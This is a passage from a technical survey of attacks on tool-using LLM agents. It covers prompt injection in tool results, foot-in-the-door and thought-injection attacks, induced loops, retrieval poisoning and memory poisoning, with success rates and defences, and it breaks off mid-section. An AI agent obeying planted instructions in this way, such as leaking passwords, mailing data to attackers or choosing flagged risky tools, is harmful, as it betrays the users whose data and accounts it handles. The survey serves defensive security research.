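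Attacks also succeeded more often when the planted text was in a field that can hold almost anything, such as the body of a social media post, than in a narrow one, such as the name of a calendar event. The researchers attribute this to instructions blending in better where readers expect free text. An email like the stranger's can also hold almost any text.

The 24% figure is still the best-known number from this literature, but it describes GPT-4 in early 2024, following a plain-text format given in its prompt. The same model family resisted the attacks much better when its developer had trained it to call tools, as developers now routinely do, although the test included only two such agents. The benchmark was also simple. The attacker's instruction filled the whole field, with no genuine review around it, and each test was a single exchange between user and agent. Nobody had tuned the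 attacks to the models, so a determined attacker might have succeeded more often.

### A harmless request first

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking ReAct Agents*, modified these attacks by placing a small, harmless request, such as a sum, before the harmful one. They called this the foot-in-the-door attack, after a 1960s finding in social psychology that people who have agreed to a small favour are more likely to agree to a large one. In their example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug on a website. The agent reads a public report about the bug, in which someone has planted two requests, to add 2 and 4 and to send the administrator's password to an outside address. The agent does the sum and then sends the password.

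The researchers tested four models on InjecAgent's cases, using GPT-4o-mini to simulate the tools. Their main results cover the 510 direct-harm cases. The figures below are success rates, as percentages of valid outputs. The last three rows come from a further experiment in which the researchers wrote the agent's thought themselves.

| What the agent received | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | Mean |
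|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 30.3 | 70.5 | 57.5 | 9.3 | 41.9 |
| Harmless request first, average of eight tools | 66.2 | 91.6 | 93.8 | 54.1 | 76.4 |
| Harmless request first, calculator only | 71.8 | 96.0 | 93.9 | 65.5 | 81.8 |
| Harmless request for a tool the agent lacks, average of eight | 37.0 | 67.7 | 54.2 | 29.0 | 47.0 |
| Harmful request alone, with the intention written into the thought | 98.3 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 95.4 | 87.8 |
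| Calculator request first, with both intentions written into the thought | 99.2 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 97.1 |
| Calculator request first, with only the harmless intention written into the thought | 96.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 | 83.3 | 93.0 |

Adding a harmless request raised the mean from 41.9% to 76.4%, and every model complied more often. GPT-4o-mini, which had mostly resisted the plain attack, went from 9.3% to 54.1%. A currency converter, a timer and a weather service all worked about as well as the calculator.

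The success rates understate the increase because they leave out invalid outputs, which became rarer when the harmless request was included. Only 51% of Llama-3.1's outputs were valid with the harmful request alone, compared with 89% when a harmless one came first. Multiplying each model's success rate by its share of valid outputs gives a rise from about 27% to about 69% of all attempts. Some of the agents may simply have handled two requests more reliably than one. That explanation would not be psychological, but the attack would be just as dangerous.

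The foot-in-the-door analogy from psychology has other weaknesses. The order of the requests mattered less than it should if complying with the small request leads the agent to comply with the harmful one. Putting the harmless request first in the text raised the attack's success rate by about 13 percentage points over putting it second, but telling the agent to carry it out first added only about 4 points, and the researchers report that every arrangement beat the harmful request alone. When the harmless request named a tool the agent didn't have, so that it couldn't comply, the average success rate over eight tools still rose for Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini, though it fell slightly for both Llama models. The analogy doesn't easily explain those rises, since the agent couldn't do the small favour. The harmless request may work partly by making the planted text look like an ordinary list of tasks.

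For the 544 theft cases the mean rose from 54.9% to 80.2%, but Mixtral barely moved, from 49.0% to 54.8%.

### Writing the agent's thought for it

Nakash and colleagues suspected that ReAct agents judge whether a request is safe while writing a thought, and then rarely reconsider. They tested this with a method they call thought injection. After the tool returned the planted text, their software inserted a fixed sentence as the model's next thought. The sentence said that the agent needed to carry out the request, and the model continued from there.

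This is a diagnostic, and an outsider who can only send email can't normally do it. The stranger in the example can get a sentence into an observation, but the model writes the text after the thought marker. An attacker who could write there would already control the orchestrator or the stored session. The closest an outsider can get is to plant text that imitates a model's reasoning, which Ye and colleagues found raised success rates considerably.

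When the thought already included the intention to carry out the harmful request, the agents did so in 87.8% of cases on average, and in 97.1% when a harmless request was also present. This fits the hypothesis very well for Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini refused the plain attack nine times out of ten but rarely refused once the action was in the thought, so any check it performs must happen mostly before or during the thought.

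The two Llama models fit this pattern less well. The paper's text reports a success rate above 83% for thought injection alone, but its detailed results show 77.6% for Llama-3.1 and 79.7% for Llama-3. The Llama-3.1 rate is only 7 points higher than for the plain attack, and well below the rate for a harmless request without tampering. So about a fifth of the time, these models didn't follow a harmful plan presented as their own thought. They appear either to have some check left after the thought or to have sometimes treated the injected sentence as a mistake to correct.

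Inserting a harmless thought also did not always help the attacker. In the main experiment, a thought that mentioned only the sum raised the mean from 81.8% to 93.0%. In the theft cases, the same manipulation lowered the mean from 80.2% to 76.2%, because Llama-3.1 dropped from 91.5% to 65.0%.

The experiment also has a more basic limit. A language model tends to continue a text consistently, and a sentence that names the next action is a very strong cue for what should follow. High compliance after such a sentence therefore doesn't prove that the model, left alone, would have done its checking in the thought. The natural transcripts help here, because Nakash and colleagues found successful attacks in which the model wrote, unprompted, that a request looked unrelated or odd, and then carried it out anyway. The researchers think this may be a habit from training on transcripts in which an action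 always follows a thought.

This need not conflict with the finding in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* that the same frozen reasoning can lead to calls with different intentions. That reasoning was the model's own and might leave the next call open, whereas Nakash and colleagues wrote reasoning that names the action outright. A thought that announces a harmful call is therefore a good reason to stop the agent.

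### Having the thought read before the action

If the agent makes its decision in the thought, a check should come directly after it. Nakash and colleagues tried three such checks, which they call reflection methods. The one that uses the least compute adds an instruction to the agent's own prompt to evaluate the safety of each thought. The other two pause the agent after any thought that follows a tool result and pass the thought to a separate reviewer. One reviewer, running on Llama-3.1-70B, checks only for signs of hesitation. The other assesses more broadly whether continuing is safe and appropriate. To measure false alarms, the researchers had GPT-4o write 1,000 harmless thoughts like those an agent might have during legitimate work.

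The table shows mean success rates over the four models, in per cent, for the direct-harm cases.

| Check | Harmful request alone | Calculator request first | False alarms on harmless thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 81.8 | None |
| Instruction in the agent's own prompt | 37.6 | 80.3 | 0 |
| Reviewer looking for hesitation | 34.3 | 69.8 | 0 |
| Reviewer judging safety | 3.9 | 6.5 | 16 |

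Asking the agent to check itself did almost nothing, and the plain attack's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 9.3% to 11.6%. The hesitation reviewer caught only attacks about which the agent had already expressed some doubt. Llama-3 does this often enough that the attack success rate fell from 93.9% to 64.3%, but for GPT-4o-mini it fell only from 65.5% to 62.0%. The safety reviewer worked far better, keeping the stronger attack's success rate at or below 13% for every model.

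The reviewer requires an extra model call after each thought that follows a tool result, and it raises a false alarm on 16 of every 100 harmless thoughts. The meeting example has two such thoughts, at steps 3 and 5. If false alarms were independent, the reviewer would interrupt about 29% of ordinary runs of this length, and a larger share of longer ones. The researchers mention the risk that users who see many warnings will start clicking through them. They don't specify what happens after an alarm. An orchestrator could stop the agent or ask the user.

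The low attack success rates probably overstate how well the method works. The reviewer's prompt contained worked examples, and some closely resemble the attacks in the test, such as a repository description that asks the agent to change a traffic light. The attacker also didn't know about the reviewer. One who did could plant text that leads the agent to write a plausible, businesslike thought, which would give the reviewer less to object to. Nakash and colleagues call the defences preliminary.

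### Does it matter when the text arrives?

InjecAgent placed the planted text in the first tool result. In the meeting example, the stranger's mail comes in the second, after the calendar. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) varied which tool result contained the planted text. The study ran 460 trials using 20 scenarios, each with a planned sequence of three tools. There were four scenarios each for leaking calendars, redirecting mail, leaking files, widening access rights and deleting data. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's target, such as an address or a file path, appeared in the arguments of a consequential tool call.

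When the planted text came with the first tool result, GPT-4o-mini followed it in 60% of trials. At later positions the rate fell to 20%, 10%, 0% and 0%. An attack can fail because the agent reads the planted text and doesn't act on it, or because the agent finishes without calling the tool that would have returned it. The falling rate alone therefore doesn't show that agents become harder to deceive as they get further into a task. Rashidi separated the two kinds of failure by counting the agent's tool calls.

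| Position of the planted text | Followed it | Read it but didn't follow | Never reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The success rate at position d is the product of two probabilities:

P(success at d) = P(text reached at d) × P(text followed, given that the agent reached it at d)

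The attack's success rate is the chance that the agent reaches the planted text multiplied by the chance that it then follows it. This gives 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60 at the first position and 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20 at the second. If only the chance of reaching the text had changed, success would still have fallen to 0.35 × 0.67, or 23%, so that change accounts for 37 of the 40 points lost. In one trial, the agent had to say what meetings the user had that week. It read the calendar and answered without opening the contact list, which contained the planted text.

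The zeros at the end are even weaker evidence of resistance. No scenario needed a fourth or fifth tool, so the agent could reach those positions only by making calls outside the plan, which it did in 5 of 40 trials. A programming error also kept the planted text from reaching the agent for five combinations of scenario and position. In the reported figures, these cases count as texts the agent never reached.

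Agents may also become more resistant as they call more tools. Among agents that reached the injected text, 67% followed it at the first position, 57% at the second and 29% at the third. Rashidi's hypothesis is that earlier, genuine tool results give the model a firmer sense of the task, so a stray instruction stands out more. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because the last two percentages rest on seven trials each and the scenarios in which an agent keeps calling tools differ from those in which it stops early.

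Rashidi recommends cleaning the first tool result, because two thirds of the successful attacks (12 of 18) came through it. This would remove most of the risk with a fixed amount of work, but only if the attacker spreads attempts evenly over all five positions, as the experiment did. A real attacker would use whatever position still works. In the file-leaking scenarios, where the agent has to find a document before it can read it, three of the four attacks succeeded at the second position. Rashidi concedes that an attacker who knew the agent's usual sequence of tools could defeat the strategy by targeting a later result. The meeting assistant has the same weakness, because it checks the calendar before it opens the mail.

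Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, never followed the planted text at any position, partly because it often didn't use its tools. With the planted text in the first result, Haiku made no tool calls in 9 of the 20 trials, including all four that involved deleting data. In the other 11 it called at least one tool, and so had the chance to read the text, but didn't act on it. Rashidi warns that Haiku's rate might climb towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if a deployment forced it to use its tools. Those 11 trials make that unlikely, though an agent that followed planted text a quarter of the time would still have about a 4% chance of not following it in any of 11 trials. Answering without looking anything up protects an agent from planted text, but also makes it much less useful to an operator.

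### Wording and time limits

Rashidi also varied the wording of the attack on GPT-4o-mini, keeping the planted text in the first tool result. The attack succeeded in 25% of trials when worded as a plain request, 55% when presented as a helpful extra, 60% when posing as an urgent system message, and 75% when it told the agent that it was now in a different operating mode. With 20 trials per wording, even the gap between 60% and 25% could be chance (p = 0.054). Either way, a filter that looks for urgent language would have missed both the plain request and the operating-mode message, which succeeded most often.

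Wording may also help explain why GPT-4o-mini followed the plain attack in 9.3% of Nakash and colleagues' cases but 60% of Rashidi's. Nakash and colleagues used InjecAgent's bare requests and a prompt that warned the agent at length about risky tool calls, while Rashidi used the urgent wording. The tasks and counting methods also differed. A success rate for GPT-4o-mini therefore means little without the prompt and planted text that produced it. None of these figures is a guide to the leading models of 2026, which are larger and specifically trained to resist such text.

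Limiting the number of turns didn't protect the agent. With limits of three, five and seven turns, attacks through the first tool result succeeded in 60%, 60% and 65% of trials, and the success rates for attacks through the second and third results didn't change. An overview diagram in the paper gives 10% for the three-turn limit, but the detailed results and the breakdown of outcomes both show 12 successes in 20 trials, or 60%. The higher figure also makes sense because a typical attack takes only two calls, one to fetch the planted text and one to obey it.

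### Steps that lead nowhere

An attacker may only want to stop the agent from working, rather than to take the user's data or money. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Agents*, studied two ways to do this. One traps the agent in a loop, repeating a command until it reaches its step limit. The other makes it carry out a harmless but irrelevant action instead of its task. These denial-of-service attacks waste computing time and fees, and can disable a service such as automated customer support.

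ReAct agents were prone to getting stuck in loops before anyone tried to cause them. Yao and colleagues saw their agent repeat the same thought and action on HotpotQA, and Zhang and colleagues describe looping as one of the most common natural failures of agents, occurring when the model lacks the information it needs for the next step. The ReAct cycle probably makes this worse. Each repetition adds another copy of the same step to the context, which makes a model that picks the likeliest continuation more likely to repeat the step again, so an attack only has to start the repetition.

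The researchers measured the effect by running 144 test tasks with simulated tools and ending the user's request with an instruction to keep repeating the last action. The figures are the percentages of tasks that failed.

| Model | No attack | Instruction to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.3 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 32.1 |
| Claude-2 | 10.5 | 88.1 |

On GPT-3.5-Turbo, an instruction to do something irrelevant instead raised failures to 26.4%. Altering the request without giving an instruction had little effect on that model. Failures stayed between 14% and 16% when the researchers paraphrased the request, replaced letters with similar-looking symbols, or added apparent gibberish optimised on another model. So the agents fell into loops because they followed the instructions in the text, not merely because they were confused.

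These high rates come from text in the user's own request. A stranger can put text there only if the user pastes it in or the service takes requests from the public. Text that arrived through a tool had much less effect. Zhang and colleagues built two working agents, one that manages a Gmail account and one that analyses spreadsheets, and planted the same kinds of instruction in the emails and files the agents read.

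| Attack | Gmail agent, in the request | Gmail agent, in a mail | Spreadsheet agent, in the request | Spreadsheet agent, in a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last action | 90 | 20 | 85 | 0 |
| Carry out an irrelevant action | 75 | 60 | 90 | 0 |

The spreadsheet agent ignored the planted text wherever it was in the file, even when the file contained nothing else. The researchers suspect that an agent which mostly computes with numbers largely ignores words in the data, while a mail agent has to understand what it reads to do its job. If so, the meeting assistant is probably vulnerable too, because it also has to understand what it reads. In emails, the request for an irrelevant action worked three times as often as the request to loop, perhaps because it looks more like ordinary business.

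Induced loops are harder to catch than the attacks on calendars and passwords, because a mail agent is supposed to read the mailbox and no single call in the loop is forbidden or unusual. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model to check the instructions for signs of attack worked less well against these loops than against openly harmful requests. The turn limit did nothing against Rashidi's two-step thefts, but it does cap the bill for a loop. The task still fails, because an assistant that uses all its turns rereading the same mail will stop before it has moved Thursday's meeting.

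## How can knowledge the agent looks up steer its plan?

An attacker can steer an agent by supplying a false fact for it to plan with, without giving it any instruction. Suppose the user asks the meeting assistant to send an expense claim to the accounts office. The request doesn't include the address, so the orchestrator searches the company's documents and adds the closest matches to the context. If one of them gives a false address, the model may write a correctly formed call that mails the claim to the wrong person.

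### What the ranking measures

Say the request becomes the vector (0.9, 0.2) and the collection holds three items. An attacker wrote the third and worded it like the question an employee would ask.

| Stored item | Vector | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| The canteen menu | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.42 |
| The accounts office's notice, with the right address | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.96 |
| The attacker's notice, with a wrong address | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.99 |

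The false notice ranks first, so the model reads both notices if the software returns two items, and only the false one if it returns one. As with the notes on Ana's mornings, the score doesn't depend on whether a notice is true or who wrote it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that retrieval systems optimise for relevance and not trustworthiness.

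An attacker who can write to the collection can plant items in it. One who can only send requests may still be able to make the agent reveal private items or combine genuine ones into a harmful plan.

### Planting items in a collection

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who picks a question and a false answer, then plants text in the collection the system searches so that the model gives that answer. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker can't read the collection, query the model or find out which retriever the system uses. The planted text must resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved, and it must lead the model to the false answer once it is in the context. The researchers wrote a separate passage for each requirement and joined the two.

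They planted five such texts for each question in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, and the software retrieved the five best matches. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 questions, and the rates on two larger collections were 99% and 91%. Both parts of the text mattered. On the first collection, texts that only repeated the question were nearly always retrieved but produced the false answer 3% of the time. Texts with only the false claim made up about half of the five retrieved passages and produced the false answer 69% of the time.

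The attack succeeded less often against a ReAct agent, at rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three collections. Zou and colleagues don't explain the drop. One likely reason is that the agent writes its own search queries over several steps, while the attacker matched the planted text to the user's original question.

Other users would have been unlikely to notice. The system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions, and the planted texts changed none of the answers. The researchers also got high success rates on a full 2018 copy of English Wikipedia, but they added the texts to that copy themselves. An attacker editing the live site would have to get the changes past its editors.

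*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) planted examples of past tasks instead of false answers. Many agents retrieve such examples to see how to handle a new request. Each planted example paired an ordinary request with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent, and contained a few trigger words. The researchers used an automated search to find words that would give any request containing them a vector close to those of the planted examples and far from all others. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by only 0.74 percentage points on average.

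| Agent | Planted items | Items in the store | Share planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 | 23,000 | 0.09% |
| ReAct question answering | 4 | 10,000 | 0.04% |
| Health records | 2 | 700 | 0.29% |

The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of items poisoned. For the health-records agent, the poisoned share was above 0.1%, and the 80% refers to how often the software retrieved only planted items, which happened in 81.2% of tests. The attacker's final outcome occurred in 62.6% of tests, and even this figure is probably too high. In one configuration of the question-answering agent, a rival attack got only planted items retrieved in just 1.2% of tests, yet scored 45.1% on the same outcome measure. The agent got about half of its questions wrong in that configuration without any attack, so the measure seems to count ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

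Besides write access, the attack needs the trigger words to appear in the victim's request. The researchers put them there themselves. A real attacker would have to influence what other people type or choose words that those people already use.

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of planted texts the attack needs. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the retrieved items. Newer attacks use a single document that is meant to work even when outnumbered. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents the false claim as an update to older knowledge. *DenialRAG* (2026) names the correct answer and denies it, so that the planted document already contains a rebuttal of the genuine ones. In tests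 of DenialRAG and four other single-document attacks on eight models, success depended strongly on the model, and no attack was best in every case.

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, 2026) instead spread the false claim over several documents, none of which contains all of it. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on three models and got past defences designed to catch a single bad document.

These rates may not carry over to production systems. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) points out that most studies index each document whole and rank it once. Production systems usually split documents into chunks and use a second model to rerank the best matches. A planted document can lose its effect if chunking separates the passage that gets it retrieved from the passage containing the false claim. The paper also presents an attack that accounts for chunking and reranking, so these steps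 mainly hinder attackers who don't plan for them.

### Attacks that need only a query

Zhang and colleagues left database poisoning out of their study as unrealistic, because they think operators maintain their databases well enough to keep outsiders from contaminating them. Zou and colleagues considered collections gathered from Wikipedia or the open web, and insiders with access to a company's files. Which view is right depends on the collection. A hospital's reviewed guidelines are much harder to contaminate than a folder where every employee can save documents.

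The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study is an ordinary user who can only send text to the application. The attack, called AI², starts by extracting stored content. The attacker words a request so that the retriever fetches a certain kind of item and the model repeats or describes it in its answer. The researchers tested this on code generators, medical assistants and agents that translate questions into database commands, using six models for each.

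| Application | Stored content drawn out (%) | Harmful plan generated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code generators | 94.43 | 82.80 |
| Database agents | 70.79 | 73.77 |
| Medical assistants | 41.08 | 96.34 |
| Average | 68.77 | 84.30 |

On average, the attacker needed 1.26 queries to get one useful item. The medical assistants revealed less, often only part of a diagnosis or dosage. The content came from public datasets, so the experiment exposed no real patients, but an attacker could send the same requests to a private collection behind the same software. If the meeting assistant searched everyone's notes with its own permissions, a colleague could use it to read notes they have no right to open.

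The rest of AI² borrows an idea from return-oriented programming, an older attack on ordinary software. Operating systems can block code from running in areas of memory meant for data, which stops attackers from running code they supply. Return-oriented programming gets around this by using short fragments of code already in the victim's program. Each fragment ends with an instruction to jump to an address held in memory. The attacker overwrites those addresses to choose which fragment runs next, and so builds a harmful program out of legitimate pieces.

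In AI², the stored items take the place of the code fragments. The attacker sends a request that contains nothing openly harmful but leads the application to retrieve certain genuine items and combine them into a harmful plan. For example, a company's handbook might describe how to clear the calendar of someone who has left. A plan that applies this legitimate procedure to Ana, who still works there, would be harmful. Someone checking the handbook for planted text would find nothing wrong.

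This second stage succeeded in 84.30% of cases on average. The highest rate for any one model and application was 99.70%, for medical assistants running on GPT-3.5. For the attack to count as successful, a code generator had to "repair" an error that didn't exist or insert a fragment the attacker wanted, a database agent had to write the attacker's command, and a medical assistant had to give the attacker's chosen diagnosis and a wrong prescription. Stronger models weren't safer. GPT-4 wrote the attacker's database commands 99.67% of the time, compared with 52.15% for Qwen2.

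The 84.30% counts harmful plans the model generated, not actions that any tool executed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tools might refuse to carry them out. The figure also can't be the success rate for the whole attack, since plans succeeded 96.34% of the time on medical assistants while the first stage extracted content only 41.08% of the time. It appears to describe only the last stage, after the attacker has obtained the necessary knowledge.

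The attack's success also depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the retriever. The researchers prepared their requests on a stand-in retriever. When it was identical to the application's retriever, every request fetched the intended items. When it was different, the rate fell to between 30% and 44%, against a baseline of 25%. Operators still can't rely on keeping the retriever secret, because many applications use a framework's default. In seven applications, some built on the frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex, retrieval and planning both succeeded in 91.44% of cases on average.

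### Memory that changes which tools the agent uses

A retrieved item can also influence how the agent carries out a task. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose long-term memory contained a planted rule about tools, such as always to use a particular one. They cleared the conversation, gave the agent a harmless task and recorded its tool calls. They used GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each on both LangChain and LlamaIndex.

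For each framework, the researchers took 36 real tools and made a safe and a risky version of each. The agent's standing instructions were to prefer the safe version, and the risky one was labeled harmful in its description. With the planted rule in memory, the agents chose the risky version in 97.2% to 100% of trials. With an empty memory or only harmless notes in it, they never did. Adding 100 harmless notes alongside the planted rule lowered the rate only slightly, to between 91.7% and 100%.

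In another test, the planted rule changed the order of the tool calls, for example by putting a money transfer before the audit meant to approve it. This worked in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials and never in the controls. Wrong order is harder to detect than a wrong tool because the agent is supposed to make both calls, so a list of permitted tools wouldn't flag either one.

The success rate stayed at 94.4% or higher for all three models even without the sentence in the agents' instructions that told them to put stored preferences above default guidelines.

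False facts in memory had a much weaker effect in a study by Sakib and Das (2026), *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*. Their agent answered 266 multiple-choice questions on machine learning, cybersecurity and networking, first with a clean memory and then with misleading statements stored in it. Across four models, 7.80% of the answers changed. The table gives the percentage for each subject and model.

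| Subject | Phi3-14B | Gemma2-9B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networking | 18.4 | 10.2 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Machine learning | 17.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 34.5 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 0 |

Phi3-14B, a small open model, accounts for about two thirds of the changes, while GPT-5.4 mini changed one answer in 266. The measure counts any change, even from a wrong answer to a right one, so it may overstate the damage.

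The two studies are compatible if models check retrieved text against what they learned in training. GPT-5.4 mini learned a great deal about networking this way and can recognise a false statement about it. But no model learns in training which mail tool a particular user prefers or where a particular company sends its expense claims, so the memory is often the agent's only source for such facts. A test with public facts will therefore tend to make an agent look safer than it is with private ones.

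### Defences at the point of retrieval

Filtering out suspicious text didn't work well in the early experiments. Zou and colleagues tried to detect planted texts by their perplexity (how unpredictable the wording is to a language model), but a language model had written much of the planted text, so it read as smoothly as the genuine passages. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because the five planted texts all differed. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on the first collection only from 97% to 87%.

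A second approach is to tell the model where each item comes from. Xu and colleagues tested a version of this by storing the developer's rules and the user's preferences separately, so that the model could tell them apart. They then added an instruction that rules always override preferences. The figures are the percentages of trials in which the agent chose the risky tool.

| Framework and model | One store | Two stores | Two stores and a priority rule |
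|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, GPT-5 mini | 100 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| LangChain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2 | 50.0 | 2.8 |
| LangChain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 63.9 |
| LlamaIndex, GPT-5 mini | 97.2 | 94.4 | 5.6 |
| LlamaIndex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 94.4 | 58.3 |
| LlamaIndex, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In most configurations, separating the stores did little unless the model also had a rule for resolving conflicts. Even with that rule, the same Claude model chose the risky tool 2.8% of the time on one framework and 58.3% on the other. When the defence failed, the model had usually read both the rule and the planted preference, but treated the preference as a rule because it was worded more forcefully. Operators would have to test this defence on the exact model and framework they use.

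Source labels also help only if the agent can tell from the label whether to trust the text. The developer is unlikely to have written a rule about the address for expense claims, so the false notice would not conflict with any developer instruction. If the attacker has taken over an employee's account, the notice would also carry a trustworthy label.

Access rights can be enforced without relying on the model's judgement. If D is the whole collection, the software can search only the part that the current user u is allowed to read:

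Dᵤ = {d in D : u may read d}

With access checks, the software removes the user's private notes before it computes any scores for a colleague's request, so the request can't bring them into the context, however it is worded. This should stop people from retrieving items they have no right to see, as long as the permissions are correct and stay attached to the items when the software copies them into the index. This benefit is inferred here, not measured, because the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested against AI² all inspect or rewrite the user's request. Access checks wouldn't stop a false notice that everyone may read, or a harmful plan built from items the attacker is allowed to see, such as the handbook's procedure for clearing a calendar.

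The remaining defence is to trust a claim only if several sources agree on it. Zou and colleagues tried a simple form of this by retrieving more texts, so that genuine ones would outnumber the five planted ones. With 50 texts retrieved, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions, and planting more texts raised the rate again. In a stricter method, the model answers from each document separately and the answers are then combined. Chen and colleagues argue that this would hardly help against AgentPoison, because the retrieved items are often all planted. It should work better against a single false document, whose claims about the other documents would no longer affect how the model reads them. Zhang also proposes isolating documents to defend against InceptionRAG, which works only if the model connects claims from different texts.

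However, isolating passages can also get in the way of legitimate questions, which often depend on the same connections between passages. On HotpotQA, a model that reads the passages one at a time may not be able to combine the facts it needs. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack spread across a collection, which makes agreement between documents weaker evidence. Agreement is also least useful for the private facts an agent depends on most. The accounts office has published its address only once, so an attacker needs just two false notices to outnumber the real one.

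## How does an attacker's text get stored in memory and act in later sessions?

The false notice about expense claims could mislead the assistant only because someone had already put it in the company's documents. An attacker who can't write to an agent's memory may still be able to make the agent write the false entry itself. The meeting assistant does this when it reads the stranger's mail and saves the false new address for Ana as a useful fact. A week later, it mails the stranger a contract meant for Ana. Putting false facts or instructions into long-term memory so that they influence later sessions is called memory poisoning.

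### Three stages

The agent must write the false entry to memory, a later session must retrieve it, and the model must then act on it. Writing has to succeed only once, while every later session gives the entry another chance. If w is the chance that the agent writes the entry, and u is the chance that any one later session both retrieves it and acts on it, the chance of at least one harmful action in n sessions is

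P = w × [1 − (1 − u)ⁿ]

With invented values of w = 0.5 and u = 0.2, the chance is 10% after one session and about 45% after ten. The formula overstates the attacker's chance because it assumes that sessions are independent. A user who never writes to Ana will never retrieve her address, and if all ten sessions went the same way, the chance would stay at 10%.

### Four ways an agent writes to memory

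Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, studied an attacker who can only place text where the agent will read it. They identify four write channels:

- **Explicit instruction.** A text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as worded.
- **Standing policy.** The system prompt tells the agent to save anything relevant, and the model judges what qualifies.
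- **Compaction.** When a session ends or fills the context window, the model summarises it and the software stores the summary.
- **Experience into procedure.** After finishing a new kind of task or recovering from an error, the agent writes down the steps as a reusable skill.

With an explicit instruction, the attacker dictates the memory entry. In the other three channels, the model selects what to store, so the attacker has to write something that looks worth storing.

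The researchers list nine vulnerabilities that make these channels exploitable. Two are limits of the model, which doesn't reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of which source a sentence came from. Two are in the prompts, where the policy for saving is vague and the compaction instructions don't require the model to treat outside text differently from the user's.

The other five weaknesses are in the surrounding software. After the decision to save an entry, nothing checks it before it is stored, and nothing checks new skills either. All sources share one context window, and an attacker can trigger compaction by sending a text long enough to fill it. Some agents also revise their own skills and treat every run without an error as confirmation that the skill works, so later versions may build on a planted step and make it harder to remove.

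Dash and colleagues derived six classes of attack from these weaknesses and tested them with a benchmark called MPBench. It has 3,240 attack cases in seven kinds of work, including mail, calendars and files. They ran it on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B with default memory settings. After each task, a judging model searched the memory store for the attacker's instruction. The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of cases in which the judging model found the instruction, whether or not the agent had done any harm.

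The researchers then opened a new session and made a related request. Their "retrieval success rate" (RSR) is

RSR = (later responses that reflect the planted entry) / (planted entries successfully written)

Despite its name, this measures retrieval and action together. The table gives both rates in per cent.

| Attack | What the planted text does | OpenClaw, written | OpenClaw, RSR | HERMES, written | HERMES, RSR |
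|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Tells the agent to remember something | 18.25 | 44.23 | 42.67 | 86.33 |
| Conditional command | Tells it to save something once the user gives a routine reply, such as "yes" | 67.89 | 13.79 | 76.00 | 92.76 |
| Repetition before compaction | Repeats a claim so that the summary treats it as important | 45.10 | 11.31 | 85.17 | 69.86 |
| False fact | States a claim as ordinary knowledge that fits the saving policy | 8.33 | 5.93 | 64.50 | 42.12 |
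| False precedent | Describes a past success that never happened | 31.67 | 11.72 | 73.33 | 35.45 |
| Planted step in a skill | Adds a harmful step to a task that the agent turns into a procedure | No such channel | No such channel | 58.33 | 61.67 |

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) built a false-precedent attack, which exploits an agent's tendency to repeat what seems to have worked before.

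Across both systems, the write rate averaged 50.46% and the RSR averaged 41.05%, but these averages describe neither system well. About 5% of all attempts on OpenClaw and about 43% on HERMES affected the later session. These figures come from multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results.

HERMES saves memories more freely than OpenClaw and compacts them after only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's model must call a search tool to retrieve a memory. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison. That is plausible, but the two systems differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show how much each feature contributes. The results also come from a single model. For mail, Slack messages and web pages, the researchers supplied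 the planted text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of having a tool return it, so agents that don't label such text might do worse.

### Why filters for instructions miss false facts

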